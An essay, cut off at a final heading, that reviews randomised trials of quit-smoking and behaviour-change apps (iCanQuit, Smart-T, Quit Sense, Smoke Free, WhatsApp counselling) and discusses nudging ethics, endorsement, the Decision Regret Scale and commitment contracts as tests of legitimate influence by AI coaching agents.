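# What trials of digital health apps show about legitimate influence by AI agents

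## What legitimate influence means and how endorsement and regret are measured

Digital behaviour-change interventions are apps, messaging programmes and devices that aim to change what people do for their health. A typical example is Quit Advisor Plus, a free app for smokers that describes the benefits and harms of each way of quitting and encourages users to set a quit date. After that it sends daily motivational messages. It also includes a diary and a tracker of what the user has gained by not smoking. Other programmes remind patients to take their tablets or prompt people to walk more.

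Influence, in the broad sense, is anything one party does that changes what another believes, wants or does. Developers build health apps to influence users, and few people object when the users asked for exactly that. People begin to have doubts when users agreed to something vaguer than what they got, or when a technique works in a way users would resent if they knew about it. They have more doubts about AI coaching agents, which pursue a behaviour goal with a user over time and decide what to say and when. As a working definition, influence is legitimate if it respects a person's ability to decide and the person accepts it when informed about it. Trials of health apps can test that definition because researchers record what people agreed to and then measure what those people did.

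### How a trial separates the app from its users

People who download a quit-smoking app are already thinking about quitting, and some would have quit without it. A randomised trial accounts for this by assigning people at random to receive the programme or not. With enough participants, the groups are similar in age, motivation and dependence, and also in things nobody measured, so the programme probably caused any later difference in behaviour.

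BinDhim, McGeechan and Trevena (2018), in *Smartphone Smoking Cessation Application (SSC App) trial*, tested the app behind Quit Advisor Plus in this way. They recruited 684 daily smokers in four countries through Apple's app store. Software assigned half of them to the full app and half to a plainer one, with similar information but no structured way of choosing a method and no daily messages. Neither the smokers nor the investigators knew who had which. After one month, 28.5% of the full-app group had not smoked at all, against 16.9% of the others. By six months the figures had fallen to 10.2% and 4.8%. (The paper's discussion gives 28.5% as the six-month rate, which is a slip.)

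Those percentages come from an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone as randomised, whether or not they used what they were offered. If researchers compared users with non-users instead, chance would no longer decide who was in which group. In this trial, smokers who used the benefits tracker had nearly four times the odds of being abstinent at one month, but people who were managing not to smoke had more reason to look at a tally of the benefits than people who had already relapsed.

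The method needs an outcome for everybody, but some participants never reply. BinDhim and colleagues handled the missing answers in three ways. For the main result, they estimated each missing answer from what they knew about the person, repeated this ten times and pooled the results. In a second analysis they counted everyone who didn't reply as a smoker, which gave abstinence rates of 26.0% against 13.2% at one month. In a third they left those people out, which gave 27.4% against 14.2%. The gap stayed between 11 and 14 percentage points in all three. The smokers also reported their own abstinence, a weakness that no statistical method can correct.

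### Six ways to influence a smoker

An app informs a smoker when it describes the ways to quit and leaves the smoker to weigh them. It persuades when it gives reasons for one conclusion. It nudges when it changes how a choice is presented, for example by listing the most effective quitting method first. *Nudges and Nudging* (Sunstein, 2025) defines nudges as approaches that steer people but leave them free to go their own way. Paying adds a reward, which changes what the smoker stands to gain. Coercion uses a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative, such as an employer's threat to dismiss anyone who smokes. Manipulation deceives people, exploits a weakness or bypasses their judgement. Legal definitions of manipulation are narrower.

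Some messages are hard to classify as either honest or manipulative. *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (Al, Hey and colleagues, 2023) discusses a trial that offered pregnant women help to stop smoking. Its website warned visitors that if they didn't enrol, they might miss out on eight free counselling sessions. The warning was true, but it also exploited loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Together with similar techniques, it nearly tripled enrolment. Al and colleagues see a case for calling this honest information and a case for calling it framing intended to manipulate. They suggest that ethics committees start by presuming a technique acceptable if it is comparable to uncontroversial influences in daily life, with exceptions for vulnerable participants.

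That standard is rather permissive for apps. Advertisers made loss framing common because it sells, so how common it is doesn't show that anybody accepted it. A message that reaches a smoker's phone during a craving is also very different from a poster. Al and colleagues themselves want more work on which everyday influences are uncontroversial, and why.

A good purpose is not enough to make influence legitimate. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, distinguishes malign influence from benign influence, which aims at healthier behaviour or better learning, and points out that benign persuaders may still use manipulative means. For example, an app might use an invented statistic to frighten a smoker into quitting. This would improve the smoker's health, but it would still be deceptive.

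### Judged by the person influenced

The best-known standard for acceptable influence relies on the judgment of the person influenced. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, specifies that a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards under ideal conditions, with time to reflect, all the relevant evidence, no temptation or inertia, and no limits on their reasoning. Nobody can put a person in that state, so the test is hypothetical and a survey can only approximate it.

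Defining the ideal conditions also raises a dispute over whether heavily discounting the future is an error to correct or a preference to respect. In an example that Pettigrew borrows, a nudge moves someone from paying £140 a month into a pension to paying £200. Whether they would assent depends on how heavily they discount the future and on how that dispute is settled. The same dispute arises over a smoker who says that cigarettes now are worth losing a few years at the end of life.

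Pettigrew's more useful point for trials is that a person can be glad of a choice without being glad that someone nudged them into it. Someone who wants to make their own decisions may be pleased to have stopped smoking but annoyed at how the app brought it about. So endorsement here means a person's later, informed judgement that they are glad to have been influenced in that way, and regret means the later judgement that they would rather not have been.

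The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it, which offers a way to decide which of a person's wants should carry authority. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want the craving not to control them. If they give in, they act on a desire of their own that they don't endorse. An app that helps them resist serves a desire they do endorse, but this justification doesn't apply when the app is pressed on someone who is content to smoke. Behavioural economists use a similar model. *Lottery incentives for smoking cessation at the workplace* describes a farsighted "planner" who wants to quit and a shortsighted "doer" who wants to enjoy a cigarette.

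Downloading a quit-smoking app is fair evidence that the user has a planner, but much weaker evidence that the planner would approve of every technique the app uses.

### When the influence changes the judge

Asking people afterwards whether they endorse an influence is a flawed test, because the influence may have changed the person who answers. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who is happily child-free until the government nudges them to adopt. They bond with the child, their values change, and they are now glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though they did not want it and the government knew their values would change.

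Sunstein concedes that some people have no preference until a nudge constructs one, and that they will then be "happy and possibly grateful" (quoted in Collins, *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*). Paul and Sunstein (2025) add in *As Judged by Themselves* that the criterion gives no single answer for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy either way. The economist Sugden (2018) makes a more basic objection, that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of "as judged by themselves".

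The objection is probably weaker against quit-smoking apps than against nudges into parenthood, because most users wanted to quit before they downloaded the app. It is stronger when the app supplies the goal, as when someone who never thought about step counts starts to care about them because a screen shows them all day.

One reply is to ask people whether they endorse the nudge both before and after it. Sunstein (2024) treats the timing as an open question, and Pettigrew shows that asking twice resolves the adoption case but fails in others. Suppose a person values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, they would value the parent's life at 12 and the child-free life at 8. They prefer adopting at both times, yet the nudge has moved them from a life they would have valued at 120 to one they value at 12. To fix this, Pettigrew averages the values of the earlier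 and later selves. With three quarters of the weight on the earlier self, adopting scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, which is below 120, so the nudge fails the test.

The repair does not fix the case of the happily child-free person, who valued parenthood at 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards, and a child-free life at 12. The same weights give adopting 38 against 12, so the nudge to adopt still passes, which is the verdict that made the original test look wrong. The later value is so high that the earlier one would need about 97% of the weight for the nudge to fail. An influence can therefore still pass the test by making people keen enough on the result. Even so, a trial team loses nothing by recording at the start whether people want this change and this kind of help, and then asking again later.

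Disclosure is another reply. Al and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Christman, who holds that a decision remains a person's own if they would not reject it after reflecting critically on how they came to it. People cannot reflect on a process they know nothing about. Al and colleagues therefore want trial teams to identify the behavioural techniques in their recruitment and disclose them to ethics committees, whose paperwork seldom mentions them. By the same reasoning, an app's users need to be told about its techniques, whether they opted in or merely failed to opt out. Some nudges may stop working once people notice them. If so, the people they influenced never had the chance to accept them, and it counts for little that those people were glad afterwards.

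The remaining reply is to check outcomes independently. Sunstein, in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, proposes that regulators presume in favour of people's informed and unbiased choices about their own lives, but let evidence about welfare rebut the presumption, because people may choose ends that make their lives worse. For an app, the evidence might be carbon monoxide in a smoker's breath, which avoids the circularity because it does not depend on the smoker's opinion of the app. This check does not show whether the app treated the smoker with respect, so it can support the smoker's own verdict but not replace it.

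### What uptake, dropout and satisfaction can show

Few trial teams ask anyone the endorsement question, so readers have to rely on indirect signs. Uptake, the share of people offered an intervention who start using it, shows whether an offer attracts people before they have tried it. Low uptake is easily mistaken for refusal. In *Engagement With mHealth COVID-19 Digital Biomarker Measurements in a Longitudinal Cohort Study*, people who had not joined a study's optional app component said in interviews that they had missed the invitation or not read it properly. An explicit refusal is more informative, but only about the offer as the person understood it.

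Dropout can reflect many kinds of experience. *Performing lifestyle changes and reducing stroke risk* describes a ten-week stroke-prevention programme whose participants logged activities on about three days a week in the second week and one day a week by the end. They complained of faults and of the time the app took, and many tired of it. One liked the idea enough to buy their own watch. People may also leave such programmes because they have reached their goal or come to dislike being prompted, and a fall in usage doesn't show which reason applies. Continued use is also ambiguous, because people keep up habits they would rather not have.

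Satisfaction questionnaires come closer to measuring users' judgment of an app. *A Smoking Cessation App for Nondaily Smokers* used typical questions about how easy and useful each part was, whether the app helped, and whether users would recommend it to a friend. People answer such questions generously. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, 21 participants spent four weeks using an app built as a sham treatment, and their average satisfaction was 91%. Their depression and quality of life did not change significantly, though a sample that small could hide a modest effect. A high satisfaction score shows that users found an app pleasant and thought it worthwhile, but not that it did them any good, let alone that they endorsed its methods.

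Researchers often combine several of these signs and call them acceptability. *The feasibility and acceptability of an app‐based intervention with brief behavioural support* describes a walking app for people with cancer. Of the eligible patients, 61% enrolled. Two of 39 users reported giving up the app within a month, and nobody said the programme had no useful parts. These are good results for a team deciding whether to run a larger trial, but the listed outcomes do not include regret.

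Willingness to choose the programme again, or to pay for it, is stronger evidence of endorsement, because the person now knows what the programme is like and gives something up to keep it. A trial team could measure this by offering participants a renewal that they would actually have to pay for. The result would still depend on income, and Frankfurt's distinction would still apply, because a person can renew a subscription they wish they did not want.

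Interviews can show how people feel about the method of influence itself. *Qualitative Exploration of Barriers to Statin Adherence and Lipid Control* reports interviews after a trial of payments and electronic pill bottles for people on statins. No interviewee voiced concern that the bottle had monitored them. This is some reassurance about the monitoring, but it doesn't show that they approved of it.

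### The Decision Regret Scale

Health researchers have a direct measure of regret. *Decision Regret Scale*, a page from the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, describes it as a measure of "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision. Patients respond to five statements on a five-point range from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". For the three favourable statements, the scores rise in steps of 25 from 0 for "strongly agree" to 100 for "strongly disagree". The scoring is reversed for the two unfavourable statements, which are about regret and harm. The final score is the average of the five and ranges from 0, meaning no regret, to 100. The table shows the scoring for one imaginary patient, with the statements slightly shortened.

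| Statement | Patient's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree | 25 |
| I regret the choice | Disagree | 25 |
| I would make the same choice again | Neither agree nor disagree | 50 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Disagree | 25 |
| The decision was a wise one | Agree | 25 |
| **Average** | | **30** |

In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016) put these statements to 258 Canadian patients two weeks after a visit to a family doctor. The mean score was 11.7. They classed 43% of patients as having no regret, 45% as having mild regret (5 to 25 points) and 12% as having moderate to strong regret (30 or more). The imaginary patient above falls into the last group because of a single neutral answer. Becerra-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not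 agreed on a cut-off, so percentages with "high regret" need careful reading. Scores also cluster near zero, which leaves little room to show that one programme causes less regret than another. The mean was 16.5 across 44 studies in the systematic review *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions*.

Al and colleagues call regret a powerful indicator of a lack of autonomy. The predictors of regret in the review are a reason for caution, since they include anxiety and poor physical health afterwards as well as conflict over the decision. People regret free choices that turned out badly, and they may not regret a choice that someone manipulated them into if it turned out well.

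Another mismatch for apps is that the scale measures regret about a decision, while regret as defined above is about an influence. A former smoker could score 0 for the decision to quit and still resent the app's messages. OHRI lets researchers insert a specific decision into the wording but make no other changes, so they could ask about "the decision to use this app" but would need a separate question about the app's methods.

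Some programmes use the prospect of regret to influence behaviour, and do not measure whether anyone regretted taking part. *Modeling lottery incentives for daily adherence* describes "regret lotteries", which use people's dislike of having missed a reward to get them to take their medicine.

A limited search found no trial of a smoking, medication or exercise app that measured regret directly. The closest was a trial by BinDhim and colleagues, in which 31.9% of the full-app group made an informed choice about quitting, compared with 19.6% of the others. Low decisional conflict, meaning little uncertainty about the decision, was also more common in the full-app group (19.5% against 3.9%). In the Canadian clinics, 22% of patients with marked conflict later had moderate or strong regret, compared with 9% of the rest. Together, these findings suggest that the full app may have spared some smokers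 regret, although the trial did not measure it.

*Long-Term Effectiveness of a Decision Support App (Pink Journey)* used the scale in a trial of an app for women considering breast reconstruction. Regret over the surgical decision did not differ between women with and without the app at one, eight or twelve months. *Knowledge, attitudes and decision regret* is a closer model for studying influence. It followed people whom the 100,000 Genomes Project had offered genome sequencing, recording their attitudes at the outset and their regret 12 to 18 months later. Mean regret among the 296 participants was low, at 12.3, but those who had been less favourable to sequencing at the start tended to regret it more (a correlation of −0.28), a pattern that a single questionnaire at the end would have missed.

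## Smoking apps for people who want to quit

Quit-smoking apps should be an easy case for legitimate influence. Trials recruit smokers who say they want to stop, usually within a month, so the goal is their own. The remaining questions are whether the apps work and whether smokers who want to quit also accept the apps' methods.

### Accepting a craving or avoiding it

QuitGuide, an app from the US National Cancer Institute, teaches smokers to avoid what makes them want to smoke. It gives them reasons to quit, helps them write a plan and identify triggers, and then suggests ways to avoid cravings. *Does living near a tobacco retailer impact the efficacy of smoking cessation* lists chewing carrot sticks and keeping busy among its suggestions.

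iCanQuit takes nearly the opposite approach. It draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to notice an unpleasant feeling without acting on it. Some exercises teach the smoker to let a craving come and go, and to see the thought of a cigarette as only a thought. Others ask what matters most to the smoker, such as family or health, and suggest small steps towards it, like playing with the grandchildren.

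*Efficacy of Smartphone Applications for Smoking Cessation* (2020) reports a trial comparing the two apps among 2,415 adult smokers from all 50 US states. Everyone smoked at least five cigarettes a day and wanted to quit within 30 days. They agreed online to try one of the apps without choosing which, and could earn up to $105 for completing the study's surveys. Neither app came with medication or coaching.

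After 12 months, 28.2% of the iCanQuit group and 21.1% of the QuitGuide group said they had not smoked in the past 30 days. Those figures leave out the 13% of participants who did not answer. If they are all counted as smokers, the rates are 24.1% and 18.7%. This measure, 30-day point prevalence abstinence, is fairly lenient, since someone who smoked for eleven months and then stopped counts as a success.

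iCanQuit's advantage shrank over the year. At three months, the odds of abstinence (the number abstinent divided by the number still smoking) were 2.20 times as high with iCanQuit as with QuitGuide. The ratio was 2.03 at six months and 1.49 at twelve. The ratios alone don't show whether iCanQuit users relapsed or QuitGuide users caught up.

All of these results are self-reported. In an appraisal for *American Family Physician*, Shaughnessy writes that the rates may be slightly inflated, but one group is unlikely to have been more optimistic than the other. That seems reasonable, because recruiters presented the study as a comparison of two apps, and neither group had much reason to think it had the worse one.

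According to *Can an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy-Based Smartphone App Help Individuals*, iCanQuit worked by increasing users' acceptance of the sensations and emotions that prompt smoking. Nobody randomised acceptance itself, so people who found quitting easier may have found cravings easier to accept. But if this explanation is right, it counts in the app's favour, because iCanQuit openly teaches the skill through which it changes behaviour, so users can reflect on how it influenced them.

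The same team compared satisfaction with the two apps among users with mental health disorders. Higher satisfaction with iCanQuit would be weak evidence of endorsement, because each participant received only one app and more of the iCanQuit users had quit.

### Most people stopped using the app within weeks

*Smoking Cessation Smartphone App Use Over Time* (Bricker, Mull and colleagues, 2022) analysed six months of log-ins from 2,133 of the trial's participants and grouped people with similar patterns of use. It classed 57% of iCanQuit users as one-week users, who opened the app on an average of two days in the first week and less than one day a week after that. Another 28% were four-week users. The remaining 15% were still opening the app about twice a week towards the end of the six months. QuitGuide had no such long-term group, and 65% of its users were one-week users.

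iCanQuit users who kept using the app were more likely to have quit. At 12 months, 23% of the one-week users were abstinent, compared with 30% of the four-week users and 56% of the long-term users. With QuitGuide, longer use made almost no difference (23% against 21%).

Bricker and colleagues caution that the link between long-term use of iCanQuit and quitting may not be causal, because users chose how much to use the app. The long-term users were older and smoked less to begin with. The app's design may also have contributed to the link. iCanQuit has eight levels, and each of the last four unlocks only after the user records seven days in a row without smoking. People who kept smoking therefore ran out of new material and had less reason to come back than people who had stopped.

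Nearly a quarter of the people who had all but stopped using iCanQuit after a week were not smoking a year later, so a developer who counts everyone in this group as a failure will be wrong about many of them. The group was so large that it probably accounts for more than two in five of the app's abstainers, assuming that similar shares of each group answered the final survey. Some may have learned what they needed in a few days. Others may have quit by another method, or would have quit without any help.

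Bricker and colleagues suggest testing ways to keep people using the app for longer, such as check-ins from staff, rewards for each day of use, or a four-week challenge that displays other users' progress. These would influence app use, but the smokers signed up to quit smoking and have no independent wish to log in every day. Pressuring them to log in therefore needs a separate justification, and the usage data aren't enough to justify it until a trial shows that using the app more makes people more likely to quit.

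### Offering an app and using it

The iCanQuit trial recruited people who had already agreed to try an app, and compared one app with another. In *Effectiveness of the Offer of the Smoke Free Smartphone App*, Jackson, Kale and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of offering an app, which is closer to what a health service might do. They recruited 3,143 smokers who were interested in quitting within a month, mostly through Facebook adverts that did not mention apps. Everyone saw a brief message encouraging them to try to quit. Half were also offered free access to the full version of Smoke Free, a popular app that guides smokers through the first three months by setting a goal, tracking progress and showing the benefits so far.

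Offering the app made no detectable difference to quitting. Seven months later, 6.8% of those offered the app and 7.0% of the others reported smoking no more than five cigarettes in six months, which counted as abstinence. Only about a quarter of those offered the app took it up.

Those who took it up did better, with 12.7% abstinent. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the app increased quit rates among smokers who downloaded it, but acknowledge that these people may have been more serious about quitting. Their conclusion is stronger than the evidence because smokers chose whether to accept the offer, so comparing accepters with the whole control group is not a randomised comparison. Subtracting the accepters from the group that received the offer gives the last row of this table.

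| Group | Smokers | Abstinent for six months | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered the app | 1,579 | 111 | 7.0% |
| Offered the app | 1,564 | 107 | 6.8% |
| Offered it and took it up | 395 | 50 | 12.7% |
| Offered it and did not take it up | 1,169 | 57 | 4.9% |

Smokers who ignored the link they were offered quit less often than smokers who were never offered one. The less determined smokers were probably the ones who ignored it, since an unused link is unlikely to have stopped anyone from quitting.

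The control group must also have included smokers who would have accepted the app and smokers who would have ignored the offer, but nobody can tell them apart because nobody offered them the app. If the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, the roughly three quarters of the control group who would have ignored it quit at the same 4.9% rate. For the whole control group to reach 7.0%, the remaining quarter must have quit at a rate of about 13.4%. The smokers who had the app quit at a rate of 12.7%. On this estimate the app added nothing, but the numbers are small, and it could have raised or lowered the quit rate by several percentage points.

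Jackson and colleagues adjusted for age, finances, level of addiction and use of other quitting aids, which reduced the accepters' advantage from 80% to 60%. This adjustment can't remove differences in determination that those measures miss. Missing answers add another bias. The team could establish the smoking status of only 42% of participants and counted the rest as smokers. Log-in records identified 355 of the 395 accepters. The other 40 were counted as accepters because they said at follow-up that they had used the app. All 40 had therefore replied, which gave them a better chance of being counted as abstinent.

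Smoke Free may still help people quit. Anyone can download it, and of the 212 control participants who said whether they had used it during the study, 51 had, which would make a real benefit harder to detect. Jackson and colleagues estimate that a trial would need around 64,000 people to detect the small effect that offering the app could produce when so few people take up the offer.

The low uptake is also relevant to endorsement. All 1,564 people offered Smoke Free had said they were interested in quitting soon, yet about three quarters did not take up the free help. Some probably never read the message, but people can clearly want to quit without wanting an app to help them.

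### How Smart-T turns answers into messages

Smart-T is a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a programme that uses current data about a person to decide when and how to prompt them. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults* (Hébert, Kendzor and colleagues, 2025) compared Smart-T with QuitGuide among 454 Americans on low incomes. All agreed to quit a week after joining and received free nicotine replacement, such as patches and gum.

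For the first five weeks, participants' phones prompted them up to five times a day with questions that took two or three minutes to answer. The questions covered recent smoking, urges, stress, alcohol, motivation to quit, whether cigarettes were within reach and whether the person was with other people. Earlier research had linked several of these factors to a lapse within about four hours. Smart-T used the answers to estimate the person's current risk of a lapse and immediately displayed a message from a library of more than 400.

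When the risk was low, the message encouraged the user to stay abstinent or gave general advice. When the risk was high, it offered a way to cope with the particular problem, such as stress or a nearby packet of cigarettes, and the app also asked whether the user would take nicotine gum or a lozenge right away. After a lapse, the message encouraged the user to go back to not smoking. The app delivered 74,830 messages, or about 330 per person over 27 weeks.

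After 26 weeks, 16.4% of the Smart-T group had not smoked for seven days and had passed a breath test for carbon monoxide, compared with 10.0% of the QuitGuide group. The app used facial recognition to check that the right person took the test. Smart-T users also did better on 30-day and continuous abstinence, but those differences could be due to chance. The messages were still going out at that point, so the trial doesn't show what happened after they stopped.

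The tailored messages may not be the only reason for the result either. Smart-T had a button for calling a counsellor, which 81% of its users pressed at least once, and 62% of its users ordered extra nicotine replacement, against 40% of QuitGuide users. QuitGuide users also had to use a separate app to answer the study's questions.

The breath tests also cast doubt on the self-reported rates in other trials. Across both groups, 36.6% of those who answered said they had not smoked for a week, but the verified rate was 18.7%. Although missing tests may explain some of the gap, iCanQuit's self-reported rate of 28.2% could be much too high, even if the difference between the two apps is accurate.

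In the trial by Hébert and colleagues, Smart-T users rated their app's helpfulness for quitting at 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.96 for QuitGuide users. Annoyance ratings were about the same, at 2.23 and 2.27. Smart-T users said they were a little more likely to recommend their app to a friend (5.69 against 5.32 on a seven-point scale).

The question that came closest to measuring endorsement was whether participants would be interested in using the app again if they needed it. The scores were 3.71 and 3.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *An Ecological Momentary Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, an earlier study of Smart-T, 57 of 59 participants said they would like to use it again if they lapsed. However, the randomised trial suggests that smokers may be nearly as willing to reuse a simpler app.

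The ratings may also be too favorable. Only 163 or 164 of the 225 Smart-T users answered these questions, and people who disliked the app may have been less likely to stay. Participants could also earn up to $449 for answering the prompts, so we can learn little from their patience with frequent interruptions about what unpaid users would accept.

Users' responses to the app's suggestions of gum or a lozenge are more informative. Users agreed in 53.5% of about 29,000 cases. They refused nearly half the time, which suggests that they felt free to say no, although some may have had no gum with them.

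### Quit Sense and the places where people smoke

Quit Sense relies less on questions and more on location, as described in *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* (Naughton, Hope and colleagues, 2023). Before the quit date, users log each cigarette and their mood, stress, urge to smoke and the company they are in, while the phone records where they are. When someone has smoked more than once in the same place, the app draws a virtual boundary around it. After the quit date, staying inside that boundary for five minutes can trigger a message suited to the place. The messages become less frequent and stop three months after the quit date, unless the user chooses to start again.

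Constant location tracking would worry many people. According to *A Context-Sensing Mobile Phone App (Q Sense) for Smoking Cessation*, an early version of Q Sense asked users for permission to collect their locations when they installed it. Naughton and colleagues add that, outside research, the app does not need to share location data with anyone.

The trial assigned 104 smokers to the app and 105 to usual care, which was a link to a National Health Service website. Three quarters of the app group installed it, a far higher share than accepted the Smoke Free app. About half of those who installed it used it for more than a week. At six weeks, 29 of 43 users said they would recommend it to a friend, 13 said "maybe" and one said no.

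At six months, saliva tests confirmed sustained abstinence in 11.5% of the app group and 2.9% of the usual-care group. Much of this fourfold difference arose because people in the app group who reported abstinence were more likely to return a usable sample. In the app group, 13 of the 25 people who said they had stayed off cigarettes returned one, compared with 3 of 16 in the usual-care group. All but one of the samples from both groups confirmed what the person had said. By self-report alone, the abstinence rates were 24.0% and 15.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

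The interviews are more useful than the quit rates for judging the app's methods. In *Smoking cessation supported by a smartphone app*, Hope, Naughton and Notley (2025) interviewed 20 participants, 15 of whom had been assigned to Quit Sense. Nine of those 15 had stopped smoking by the time they were interviewed, a higher share than in the trial as a whole, so the interviews probably overrepresent satisfied users.

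Many of them singled out the preparation phase. They liked committing to a quit date and counting down to it, and logging each cigarette made them notice how often they smoked without deciding to. One man had always felt that quitting was just out of reach, until the app helped him work out why he smoked. "That was the key to the lock for me," he said. Others described the messages as a positive voice, and some said a message came at a useful moment, such as on a drive to work when they usually smoked.

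Logging also led some people to smoke less by making smoking tedious and slightly shameful. One man sometimes skipped a cigarette because he couldn't face reporting it. A woman said she became embarrassed, "like I had someone watching over me", and cut down from two cigarettes to one. An app that works this way pressures people as well as informing them. But these users did the logging themselves and could explain exactly how it affected them, so it didn't bypass their judgement. Embarrassment could also backfire, as when another woman felt so bad after she started smoking again that she stopped using the app when she might have needed it most.

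The complaints were mostly practical. The app sent unwanted battery notifications and caused other apps to crash. Messages became repetitive, especially for people who smoked only at home during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Some people wanted a counsellor or nicotine patches instead of digital support. When Hope and colleagues asked how to improve the app, users wanted credit for cigarettes they hadn't smoked, and messages timed to when they were most likely to want to smoke, which would require the app to predict their behaviour more closely.

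Participants were also unconcerned about giving their phone numbers and addresses when they registered, because they saw that a university and the NHS were involved. They trusted those institutions, and a commercial developer tracking the same smokers could not assume the same trust.

### Counsellors on WhatsApp

*Mobile Chat Messaging for Smoking Relapse Prevention* (Luk, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Hong Kong of 590 people from two quit-smoking services who had not smoked for 3 to 30 days. Everyone continued with their usual treatment. For three months, half could also chat with a counsellor on WhatsApp and use a supportive chatbot, while the others received eight text messages with general advice.

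Six months after joining, 45.9% of the chat group had passed a breath or saliva test, compared with 35.5% of the control group. A third of the chat group had relapsed, meaning they had smoked for seven days in a row, compared with 45% of the control group. The team followed up 98% of participants, and the chats had ended three months earlier, so these results are better evidence of a lasting effect than Smart-T's.

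It also supports Shaughnessy's argument about self-report, which, at least in this trial, exaggerated how many people had quit but barely changed the difference between the groups. When participants reported whether they had smoked in the past week, the abstinence rates were 65.6% and 54.7%, both about 20 points higher than the verified rates. The difference between the groups was 10.9 points by self-report and 10.4 by testing.

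The result is weak evidence about chatbots, because live counsellors did much of the chatting. The trial's registration, as reproduced on BiotechHunter, describes a trained counsellor who talks to each participant individually and a chatbot that fills in when the counsellor is unavailable, such as at night. *Behavior Change Techniques Associated With Abstinence in a Chat-Based Smoking Cessation Intervention* describes a similar WhatsApp programme, in which participants received at least one standard message a week and could reply to start a live conversation. This gave them a good deal of control over how much influence they received. Because the Hong Kong team tested the counsellor and the chatbot together, nobody can tell what the chatbot contributed, or what a fully automated one such as QuitBot would have achieved with the same people.

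The participants were also a select group who had joined a quitting programme and gone at least three days without smoking. The entry criteria listed by Veeva excluded people who had a diagnosed mental illness or regularly took psychotropic drugs. The participants already had a very clear goal of quitting, so the aim of the messages is easy to defend. The same messages may not suit smokers who are undecided about quitting.

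### A shared goal and a separate question about method

These smokers wanted to quit before they saw the app, so if they are glad to have quit, that judgement need not have come from the app. Whether they endorse the method is harder to establish, because success affects how people remember the help they received. In a pilot trial comparing Pivot, a commercial quitting programme, with QuitGuide, 90% of the people in each group who said they had quit credited their programme with helping them (Marler, 2023). Both programmes may have helped nearly everyone who quit, but it is at least as likely that people who succeed give generous credit to whatever they were using at the time. A trial measuring endorsement would therefore need to ask both the people who quit and those who kept smoking about particular techniques, such as location tracking or the embarrassment of logging a cigarette.

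Participants said at the outset that they wanted to quit within days or weeks, but some will have changed their minds since. An app that kept prompting them would be pressing a goal on people who no longer hold it. Quit Sense addresses this by ending its location-based messages after three months unless the user restarts, and iCanQuit encourages people who lapse to set a new quit date but does not require it. Both are sensible safeguards, since the influence does not continue indefinitely if the user does nothing.

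The case that these apps influence people legitimately is strong for their aims and weaker, but still favourable, for their methods. Users could refuse suggestions, those interviewed could explain how the techniques affected them, and those who answered about annoyance reported low levels on average.

The Quit Sense interviews show that the many people who stopped using the apps had not all rejected them. Some had quit smoking or switched to vaping. One man found the app very useful while preparing to quit, but stopped using it on his quit day because it had advised him to throw away anything that reminded him of smoking, and he decided that this included the app. Others lapsed and felt ashamed, or did not like digital support in the first place. Some people probably also left because the repetitive messages bored them, though in the interviews the complaint is clearer than its effect.

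Researchers can't learn much about why someone stopped using an app from whether they quit smoking. A person who stopped using it after a week and no longer smokes may have found it useful, useless or unpleasant. Researchers could easily ask. Naughton and colleagues texted people who had not installed Quit Sense after eight days and invited them to choose one of five reasons. A similar text to people who stop using an app could offer "I've quit", "it got repetitive" and "I didn't like how it worked" as separate answers.

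## Rewards, deposits and commitment contracts for quitting and exercise

In a commitment contract, a person agrees in advance to lose money or options if they miss a goal of their own, such as quitting smoking or exercising more. A smoker might hand over $150, for example, and get it back only after passing a nicotine test. Signing such a contract looks like stronger evidence that someone endorses the pressure than a good satisfaction score, because they asked for it and have something to lose. However, people sign before they know what the pressure feels like, and they may misjudge the deal.

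### Why anyone would want a penalty

Economists explain the demand for commitment contracts by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present over everything later. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, estimated its strength among members of an American gym. On average, a visit was worth $9.66 to a member in later health benefits. When deciding whether to go, though, members counted everything in the future at only 55% of its value, so the visit felt worth about $5.30.

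Suppose that going to the gym on Thursday would take $7 worth of effort. On Monday the member, as planner, intends to go, because the effort and the benefit both lie in the future and the benefit is larger. On Thursday the member, as doer, stays at home, because the effort is now immediate and the later benefit feels worth only $5.30.

A $5 penalty for staying at home, payable later, would change Thursday's decision. The member would then weigh $7 of effort against 55% of $14.66, which is about $8.06, and would go. A $5 reward for going would have the same effect. Payments for quitting smoking work the same way. The trial protocol *PERSonalised Incentives for Supporting Tobacco cessation (PERSIST) among healthcare employees* explains that these payments attach an early reward to a change whose benefits normally come much later.

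The member will want the penalty on Monday only if they foresee what will happen on Thursday. Carrera and colleagues found that members expected to count future benefits at 84% of their value. At 84%, the visit would feel worth about $8.10, so this member would expect to go anyway and see no need for a contract. Economists call people sophisticated if they fully foresee their present bias and naive if they don't foresee it at all. The average gym member was in between. Someone who partly foresees the bias may sign a contract that is too weak to work and then pay the penalty as well.

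### Six thousand smokers who did not say no

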